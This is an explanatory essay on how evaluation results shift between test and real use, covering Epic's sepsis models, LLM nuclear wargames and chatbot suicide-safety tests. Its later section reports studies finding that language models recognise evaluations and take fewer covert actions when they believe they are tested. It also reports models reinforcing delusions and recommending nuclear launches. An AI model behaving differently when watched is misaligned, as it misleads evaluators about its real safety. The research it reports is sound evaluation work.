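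Evaluating only the predictions made before a patient meets the formal criteria doesn't solve the problem, because clinicians usually act sooner. In 85% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis.

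Kamran and colleagues suspect that Epic's model relied on clinicians' judgement, since its inputs include antibiotic orders. But earlier prediction is also harder, because the records contain less. The typical sepsis patient had 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two explanations, the team built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Moving from the later point to the earlier one lowered this model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison suggests that reliance on clinicians explains some of the drop, but the difficulty of early prediction may explain more.

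Treatment orders are also an imperfect sign of what clinicians knew. A doctor may order a lactate test as a precaution, and an alert an hour later might still speed up antibiotics. Even so, the last row of the table is much closer than the others to the situation a hospital would buy the model for.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, with antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and no increase in their use. Lives saved would be a better measure than AUROC if the evidence were sound, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, identify weaknesses in the study behind the 44%. The study compared patients before and after the alert was introduced and used billing codes to identify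 sepsis, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

Recording more of the milder sepsis cases would be another selection effect, and it could be large. If 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die each year, and staff start recording another 60 milder patients a year who all survive, the odds of death fall by 43% although the same number of people die. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

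### Differences between hospitals

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three independent studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and obtained 0.65. Part of the difference comes from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on an earlier Michigan study says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when sepsis began.

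Performance also varied between hospitals. The largest of the three studies, by Lyons and colleagues, found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker people.

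The nine hospitals show covariance between loss and need. According to patient numbers from Patel and colleagues, the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, had about 59% of the sepsis cases. The average AUROC across the nine hospitals is 0.65, but weighting each hospital by its number of sepsis cases lowers it to 0.61. Hospitals with many septic patients have the most reason to want a warning system, but they should have expected this one to perform worse than the average suggested.

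### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi reported an AUROC of 0.90 for it in an emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. The near-collapse that Kamran and colleagues found therefore seems to be a fault of the original model, though Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used that version.

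The good results leave out some of the patients who matter most. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which in their study required a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having it, and an alert for that patient would count as false. This selective labelling affects patients whose lives a warning could save. They also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

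Dutta and colleagues ran the new model silently on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospital network, so its scores could not influence treatment. They repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and reported no significant loss of performance before treatment. In Kamran and colleagues' data, a lactate test was the first sign of treatment in nearly half of sepsis cases. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop fits their conclusion poorly, although the model's precision improved in the same analysis.

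The overall 0.89 also depends on the mix of patients. About 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below someone seriously ill. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases, AUROC was 0.75. A ward doctor deciding how far to trust an alert should use the lower figure.

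*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured performance depends on what counts as a case. The study analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Boston in two ways. The usual patient-level analysis takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for a patient with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for a patient without it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. But clinicians don't know when the last eight hours before sepsis have begun. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, AUROC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose from about 6 to 24 for each true one.

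Tuttle and colleagues simulated a common alerting rule, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, and AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had silenced the later alerts that mattered. They used the model without local training, which probably explains part of the low result. Dutta and colleagues trained the model locally and found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon, but they did not test muting.

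### Correcting by reweighting

If an evaluator knows how the tested cases differ from those in use, reweighting can correct the average. Each tested case counts for more if its kind is commoner in use than in the test, and for less if it is rarer. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give a formula that also corrects for missing outcomes:

loss in use = average over all logged cases of [ p_use(x) / p_log(x) ] × [ D / π(x) ] × L

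Here x is everything recorded about a case, and p_use(x) and p_log(x) are the frequencies of such cases in use and in the log. D is 1 if someone recorded the outcome and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the probability that D is 1 for a case like x. If staff recorded the outcome for only one in ten cases of some kind, each case with a recorded outcome represents ten.

Suppose a hospital has a log of 1,000 patients and wants to know how often a diagnostic tool will be wrong in a new clinic, where 80% of patients will be severely ill. Doctors recorded a definite diagnosis for most of the severely ill patients in the log but few of the mildly ill ones.

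| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the log | 900 | 100 |
| Patients with a definite diagnosis | 90 | 80 |
| Tool wrong among those | 9 | 24 |
| Share of patients in the log | 90% | 10% |
| Share of patients in the new clinic | 20% | 80% |
| Weight for the new mix | 0.22 | 8 |
| Weight for missing diagnoses | 10 | 1.25 |
| Combined weight | 2.2 | 10 |

The raw error rate is 33 out of 170, or 19%. The reweighted rate is (9 × 2.22 + 24 × 10) / 1,000 = 26%. Correcting only for the missing diagnoses would give 12%, which is further from 26% than the raw rate is.

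With only two situations, an evaluator could get the same result by applying the conditional failure rates of 10% and 30% to the clinic's mix. The formula is more useful when each case has dozens of recorded features and no two cases are alike. The evaluator then has to estimate the weights, and errors in them affect the result. Ulichney and Coston reduce this problem by combining the weights with a second model that predicts the loss directly. On a database of intensive-care records, their method estimated the true loss more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two kinds of selection.

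### When the logs lack the needed cases

Reweighting fails if the log has no cases of a kind that occurs in use, because there are no results to weight. Suppose that 5% of the clinic's patients will be pregnant and that the log contains no pregnant patients. The formula then includes no errors for them, as if the tool were never wrong on them, and gives about 24.7%, assuming the other patients keep the same mix. The true rate could be anywhere from 24.7% to 29.7%. That range may be acceptable for the clinic as a whole, but the failure rate for pregnant patients could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The same problem affects a system that officials will use only in a crisis if its log contains no crises.

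A log with a few high-stakes cases is more useful than one with none, but an estimate for high-stakes use then depends almost entirely on those few. In a log of 1,000 cases with ten crises, each crisis would get a weight of 100 in an estimate for crisis-only use, so one more failure among them would raise the estimated failure rate by ten percentage points.

Reweighting also fails if selection depends on something that nobody recorded. A doctor may order a definitive test because a patient looks unwell in a way that never enters the file. Tested patients then differ from untested patients with identical records, so those with a known diagnosis no longer represent the rest. As Ulichney and Coston note, one cannot tell from the data whether this has happened. The formula also assumes that patients with the same records have the same outcomes in the log and in the new clinic, which one cannot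 check from the data either.

Experts can sometimes estimate the outcomes that are missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where a treatment decision can mean that nobody learns whether a patient would have recovered. It scores the model against the actual outcome where that is known and against experts' estimates where it isn't. Keeping the two results separate is sensible, because experts' estimates may share the errors of the original decisions.

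### Giving a range instead of a number

When the decision-maker may have seen something that isn't in the records, an evaluator can still calculate bounds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for judges who have information about a defendant that the algorithm lacks. The most cautious bounds come from assuming first that the system was right in every hidden case, and then that it was wrong in every one. For the clinic, they are 19% and 53%.

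Bounds this wide may not even show which of two systems is better. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, imagines a population in which a quarter of outcomes are known, half of them "yes" and half "no". One predictor always answers "no" and another always answers "yes", so they do equally well on the known cases. If every hidden outcome is "no", the first is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and the second in 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is "yes", the figures swap. No amount of further data collected in the same way would show which of these possibilities is true.

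Narrower bounds require an assumption about how different the hidden cases can be. Mansouri limits the odds of an outcome among hidden cases to between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among known cases with the same records. With Γ = 1, the hidden cases resemble the known ones and reweighting is valid. If the known probability is p, the hidden probability lies between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

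With Γ = 2 for the tool's errors, the error rate among mild patients without a diagnosis could be from 5% to 18%, compared with 10% among those with one. For severe patients without a diagnosis, the range is 18% to 46%. Combining these ranges with the known cases gives an error rate in the new clinic of 23% to 30%, before any allowance for the small sample. Under this assumption, the patients without a diagnosis could change whether the tool meets a limit of 25%, but not whether it meets a limit of 35%.

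The method's weakness is that the existing data can't show what Γ should be. Someone has to justify a value using knowledge of how doctors decide whom to test, or recover some of the missing outcomes and check. Mansouri also gives an order for recovering them, starting with those that would narrow the range most for their cost. In a test on loan records with some repayments deliberately hidden, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large losses, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

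The clinic would gain even more from choosing carefully which patients to follow up. In its log, 810 mild patients and 20 severe ones have no diagnosis. Because severe patients will make up most of the clinic's work, following up those 20 would remove about two-thirds of the gap between 23% and 30%. Following up all 810 mild patients would remove only the remaining third.

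## Language models that behave differently in a crisis

Reweighting can correct the mix of situations in a test only if the evaluator has divided the cases into the right situations. A language model's behaviour can change sharply with a detail that nobody thought to record, such as a deadline, the language of the prompt or something the user wrote an hour earlier. If that detail never varies in the test, the evaluator measures one failure rate and has no sign that the rate would be different if the detail changed. Game theorists worry about a similar problem, where a strategy looks sound in ordinary play but fails in positions that play rarely reaches.

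### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

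The possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full strategic nuclear exchange. Payne scored each action for the analysis. The full exchange scored 1,000, and the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, was 450. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

The scenario stated a deadline in twelve of the 21 games. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

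| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Claude is first in the last column and GPT-5.2 is second, but in games with a deadline GPT-5.2 was first and Claude was last. The last column also combines games in different proportions for different models, because half of Claude's games had a deadline and two-thirds of the other models' games did. If half of GPT-5.2's games had had a deadline, its win rate would have been about 38%.

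The escalation figures matter more than wins, because winning a nuclear crisis is a poor measure of safety. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games. In games with a deadline, its median was 900, and it used them in every game. Its rate across all games was 64%, compared with 79% for Gemini and 86% for Claude. A buyer who wanted the model least likely to use nuclear weapons would choose GPT-5.2 based on the pooled figures, even though its rate under a deadline was the highest possible.

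Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one, for a different reason. Its median peak escalation was around 850 in both conditions, so its own behaviour seems to have changed little. Its opponents played differently, above all GPT-5.2, which lost all three of its games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one. When a system's results depend on what others do, they can differ between situations even if its own behaviour doesn't.

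GPT-5.2's opponents made the same mistake as the office that came to trust System A. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to carry out its threats, and forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign that turn. Its earlier restraint was poor evidence of how it would act on the last turn before a deadline, although it was good evidence for other quiet turns.

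The quiet games were also somewhat worrying, because the models showed restraint only by using less force. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game.

### What 21 games can establish

GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference and the wins were spread at random, this would happen about 3% of the time. That suggests deadlines may matter, but the sample is very small, and confidence intervals for win rates from four and eight games are wide.

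A second weakness is that Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones. In Payne's breakdown of GPT-5.2's games, the scenarios without a deadline are shifts in the balance of power and tests of an alliance, while those with one include a regime fighting for survival and a fear that the enemy will strike first. A leader whose regime is about to fall might escalate even without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from that of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause. Running every scenario with and without the time limit would separate the two effects.

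The simulation also included random accidents, which had a small probability of replacing a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the affected model was told. Accidents produced both of the full strategic exchanges attributed to GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final nuclear warning (scored 950) in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign (scored 725) in the other. Only Gemini chose a full exchange deliberately, and it did so once.

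Accidents caused GPT-5.2's most extreme outcomes, but they can't explain why it escalated further in games with a deadline. Replacing the two accidental scores of 1,000 with those of the actions it chose, 950 and 725, lowers its median peak in deadline games from 900 to about 790, still far above the median of 175 in games without a deadline. Both chosen actions were also well past the threshold for tactical use.

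Payne suspects that training on human feedback, in which people reward a model for answers they approve of, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure can override. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Whatever the explanation, it follows from the study that evaluators testing how a model behaves in a crisis should vary the time pressure as well as the opponent and the story.

### Later wargame studies

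The design of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) avoids some of these problems. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional nuclear power, against a rival that had no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model chose only the last move. Touchent varied how much of a disputed resource each side held, so that Alpha was losing, tied or winning. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times per scenario. The table gives the English-language results for four of the nine models.

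| Share of runs with a nuclear launch | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus launched nine times out of ten when Alpha was losing and never otherwise, so its 30% average doesn't match its launch rate in any scenario. Haiku has the lower average, but Opus was safer in the level and winning scenarios. If those two scenarios are equally common, Opus launches less often than Haiku overall as long as Alpha is losing in fewer than 20% of cases. Haiku is much safer for someone who expects to consult a model only when losing.

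Touchent mainly studied the effect of language, which few evaluators would consider part of a military situation. When Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the sides were equally strong, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Models were not always more cautious in other languages. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and all French and Portuguese runs, so an English-only test would have understated its launch rate in French and Portuguese.

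Even an instruction about which language to use had a large effect. In a follow-up experiment, Touchent told Sonnet to write all its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, although the prompt was already in English. Telling it to reason in Japanese about the same prompt gave a rate of 37%. A government department could add a line like that to its standard prompt for clerical reasons without suspecting that it had changed the advice.

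Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on more realistic questions. The team comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team used real countries as the decision-makers. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

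In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model (58%) but also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%), a combination that an average escalation score would hide.

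The country a model advised affected how often it threatened or used nuclear weapons more than the wording of the prompt did. Across all models, the rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this a bias, because some countries' actual doctrines rely more on nuclear threats. When added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate increased by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

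The four-point change is small compared with what Payne found in the same model. This may be because deadlines matter more than stakes, or because a single multiple-choice question gives a model less opportunity to change its behavior than a game of many turns. The study had no deadline condition, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in all of those with one. It launched in every English run of Touchent's vignette, and it chose nuclear use in under 2% of its responses to Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios. None of these figures is a general rate of nuclear use for GPT-5.2. Touchent's prompt called for a winning move in the last round against a defenceless enemy, while in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios a real state with real commitments could choose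 conventional force or restraint. An official using one of these figures has to decide which set-up is closest to the intended use, and may well find that none is close.

Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% the runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. These mixed prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one run out of five, an evaluator who runs the prompt once will miss it 80% of the time. Repeating the prompt solves that, but even 500 runs of one scenario don't show how the model behaves in others.

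### Distress develops over a conversation

A person who asks a chatbot for help with a farewell letter may be leaving a job. If they said earlier in the conversation that they wanted to die, the letter may be a suicide note. A test that presents only the last message can't include the second case, so tests involving users in distress must treat the whole conversation as the situation.

A model that fails on 1% of messages, each independently of the others, will fail at least once in 18% of conversations in which it answers 20 messages. The per-message figure is accurate, but it understates the chance that a person in a crisis will encounter a failure during a conversation.

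Anthropic published results for its Claude models on three tests about suicide and self-harm. The first uses a single message. The second uses a conversation of several turns and checks whether the model asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. The third uses real conversations with older Claude models, which users had shared through a feedback button, and has the newer model continue them from the middle. The older models had sometimes handled these conversations badly, and a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already.

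| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, the three models are within 1.5 percentage points of each other. On the continuation test, Opus 4.1 is 55 points behind Opus 4.5. Opus 4.1 fails twice as often as Opus 4.5 on the first test, three times as often on the second and seven times as often on the third. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 score about the same on single messages, but Sonnet fails three times as often as Opus when it has to recover a conversation that has gone wrong.

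More chances to fail can explain only part of this. Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of single messages and in 14% of scenarios on the second test, which is the rate we would expect from about 11 independent messages. Opus 4.1 failed on 2.8% of single messages, so its rate over the same number of messages would be about 26%, but it failed in 44% of scenarios. The comparison is rough, because the second test also checks for behaviour that the first may not require. Still, it suggests that Opus 4.1 got worse as conversations went on.

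The 91% and the 86% come from different conversations, so they don't show that Opus 4.5 handles a troubled conversation better than a fresh one. Anthropic says the continuation test measures how well a model recovers from an earlier model's mistakes, not how likely a conversation is to go well from the start. Anthropic ran all three tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the company's app. The app also has a separate program that scans conversations and can display a banner with crisis resources, so the scores describe the model and may understate the safety of the product.

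Anthropic used the same continuation method to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can reinforce a delusion. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Opus scored below Sonnet on this test, although it had scored higher on self-harm. Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. In simulated conversations, the same three models had scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, where lower is better. The continuation test therefore revealed a weakness that the simulated conversations had not.

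Other researchers have found conflicting effects of longer conversations. *MINDEVAL* (2025), a test of mental health support with simulated patients, found that models did worse in longer conversations and with more severe symptoms. 404 Media reports on a study of delusional users in which the safer models became more cautious as the chat went on. These results could both be true if longer conversations amplify a model's existing tendencies, but checking this would require testing the same models on the same conversations.

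Models can also fail by withdrawing. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* warns therapists that a chatbot may disengage when a person needs more engagement. A test that counts only harmful content would miss this failure. Chatbot tests, like tests of collision warnings, therefore need to measure two error rates, one for doing harm and one for failing to help.

### Why OpenAI's two figures can't be multiplied

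OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so that would be 1.35 million people a week. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 people.

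In the same announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Because the test used difficult conversations, the remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.35 million people to conclude that ChatGPT fails about 120,000 suicidal users a week.

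That calculation applies a failure rate from one set of cases to another. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, and said the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. The test's failure rate is therefore higher than the rate among all such conversations, by an unknown amount.

The 0.15% is also a share of users, while the 91% is a share of test conversations, and a person in a crisis may return many times in a week. If one real conversation in ten were as hard as those in the test, and the model failed on 9% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest, its failure rate per conversation would be 1.8%. With one conversation each, about 24,000 of the 1.35 million users would experience a failure in a week. With five each, about 117,000 would, which is close to the naive total only by coincidence.

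Even if OpenAI had tested typical conversations, its figures would have two other gaps. The prevalence figure covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who never state their intention, with whom the model may do worst. The compliance rate doesn't measure severity, because a breach of OpenAI's guidelines can be anything from a clumsy phrase to a dangerous response. OpenAI could estimate the actual failure rate by having clinicians score a random sample of the conversations it flags and a smaller sample of those it doesn't.

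The improvement from 77% to 91% is better supported. If both versions were tested on the same hard conversations, the newer one failed less than half as often.

### Transluce's simulated users

Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger comparison on August 31, 2026. It ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 artificial users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. It made the users more realistic with anonymised patterns from real conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic supplied. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

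The recent models did far better than their predecessors. Transluce found almost no cases in which they endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer API, not as most people had used them.

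Most of the remaining failures occur when a request looks like an ordinary task, such as writing a story about suicide that closely matches the user's own circumstances, or drafting farewell notes to relatives. Transluce reasonably describes the creative writing as a grey area, since plenty of people write fiction about suicide without being in danger. But "user in crisis" is too broad a category to average over for these models, just as "emergency" was for ChatGPT Health. Their failure rate is close to zero when the crisis is obvious and the user asks about it directly, and considerably higher when the user asks them to carry out a task.

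A single response can also be both good and bad. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly urge a user to seek support while supplying the material that caused concern. Such a response would pass a check for a helpline number but fail a check for harmful content. Transluce scores 14 behaviours separately and so records both facts, which a single pass rate would lose.

Like OpenAI's 91%, the range of 2% to 36% doesn't give the share of real conversations that go wrong, because Transluce wrote many of its users to be difficult. The figures are much better for comparing models, because every model can face the same users, which never happens in real use. Fifty thousand conversations across 77 variants is about 650 each, but those 650 come from only 157 invented people, so there are fewer distinct situations than conversations.

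Transluce also found that, apart from the banners that show crisis resources, the consumer apps are generally no safer than the developer interface that most evaluators use. The banner may help, but an evaluator reading Anthropic's scores shouldn't assume that the rest of the app makes up for the model's failures.

Two other 2026 studies found similar weaknesses. In one, Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the six models Mpathic tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly.

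In October, Scale AI published DistressBench, a test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that the chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that this failure occurred in 35% of test conversations and was most pronounced in conversations of several turns. Voss's headline gives the figure as 35% of chatbots, which is a different claim. The average could mean that every model fails in about a third of conversations or that about a third of the models fail in all of them, and a user choosing between chatbots would need to know which.

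DistressBench and Transluce's study can both be right, because a model can recognise distress and avoid encouraging suicide but still not mention a helpline. The first two behaviours are improvements over 2024, and a test that counts only helpline referrals would not measure them.

### Being tested is a situation too

Every failure rate in this section comes from a test. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in the two, and the evaluator sees only how it behaves in tests.

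There is good evidence that models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from one or the other. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, when they treat the task as a test in their reasoning.

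A model might fail in 2% of crises when it recognises a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of test cases, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 3.6%, but users will face a rate of 10%. Reweighting the test cases by topic, severity or length of conversation won't correct this error, because the model's behaviour depends on whether the case looks real.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a launch rate from something that looks like a game may overstate how readily a model would recommend a nuclear strike to an official considering a real one. When Touchent asked models directly whether to launch a strike, several refused to answer, Sonnet in particular. When Touchent presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine took part and most launched. This doesn't show that the models recognised a test, since a game is a different request.

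Rare situations make the problem worse, because a crisis's rarity is itself a clue that the prompt is a test. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 comes from a test, half of all test prompts describe a nuclear crisis, and one real prompt in a million does. A prompt about a nuclear crisis is then about 500 times as likely to be a test as to be real, however well the evaluator writes it. Conversations about suicide are common enough for a test to blend in, and evaluators can build their tests from real ones, as Anthropic did. There is no comparable archive of officials consulting a language model during a nuclear crisis.

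## Constructing a risk measure for a given situation

A deadline changed how GPT-5.2 played a simulated nuclear crisis, and an earlier message about wanting to die changes what a farewell letter means. To report such differences, an evaluator has to decide which situations to separate and how to turn the losses in each one into a number. The evaluator should choose the situations first, because that choice usually matters more.

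### Drawing the boundaries

A situation has to be recognisable when the system acts, so the list can include "patients with a fever and low blood pressure for whom nobody has ordered antibiotics" but not "patients who will turn out to have sepsis". The list should also match the rule people follow in deciding when to use the system. If doctors open a diagnostic tool only when they are stuck, the evaluator needs the failure rate for cases where a doctor asked for help, and failure rates by disease are a poor substitute.

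The cases grouped into one situation should have similar stakes. If a single measure covers questions about both hay fever tablets and insulin doses, good results on the tablets can hide dangerous errors on insulin, which is the same problem as with an average across all situations.

The list also needs a row for everything else. Without it, the frequencies don't add up to 100%, and cases that nobody anticipated aren't counted. An evaluator of driverless cars who hadn't thought of stopped school buses would at least have counted them in this row. A high failure rate in this row suggests that a situation is missing from the list.

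Finally, the evaluator should settle the list of situations before seeing any results. Drawing the boundaries afterwards can hide a failure by merging it with harmless cases, or make chance variation look like a problem in one situation. Suppose a system fails in 2% of cases in every situation, and an evaluator tests 50 cases in each of 20 situations. There is an 80% chance that at least one situation will show a failure rate of 6% or more. A situation with such a result is worth testing again on new cases.

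Even a list that meets these conditions can hide a failure if its boundaries run the wrong way. Take an invented collision warning that faces 10,000 demands:

| Missed demands | Dry | Rain | All weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 72 of 7,200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 80 of 8,000 (1.0%) |
| Night | 18 of 1,800 (1%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) |
| All hours | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 138 of 10,000 (1.4%) |

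If an evaluator reports the miss rate by time of day and then separately by weather, all four figures will be below 5%, even though the system misses one demand in five on rainy nights.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives a real example of the same kind. It compares the errors of the best available model for predicting a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by age, by race and by both together. The errors varied significantly between groups defined by both age and race, in a way that the separate breakdowns did not make clear.

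Someone who knows the work has to judge which combinations of features are likely to matter. Splitting cases by every available feature would leave most situations with hardly any cases, since ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 situations.

### Four measures

Let L be the loss on a case, with higher numbers worse, and let S be the situation. Four measures cover most needs:

- The conditional mean is the average loss in one situation: m(s) = E[L | S = s].
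- Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that only a fraction α of cases exceed: VaR_α(L) = the smallest z for which P(L > z) ≤ α.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases: CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from 0 to α.
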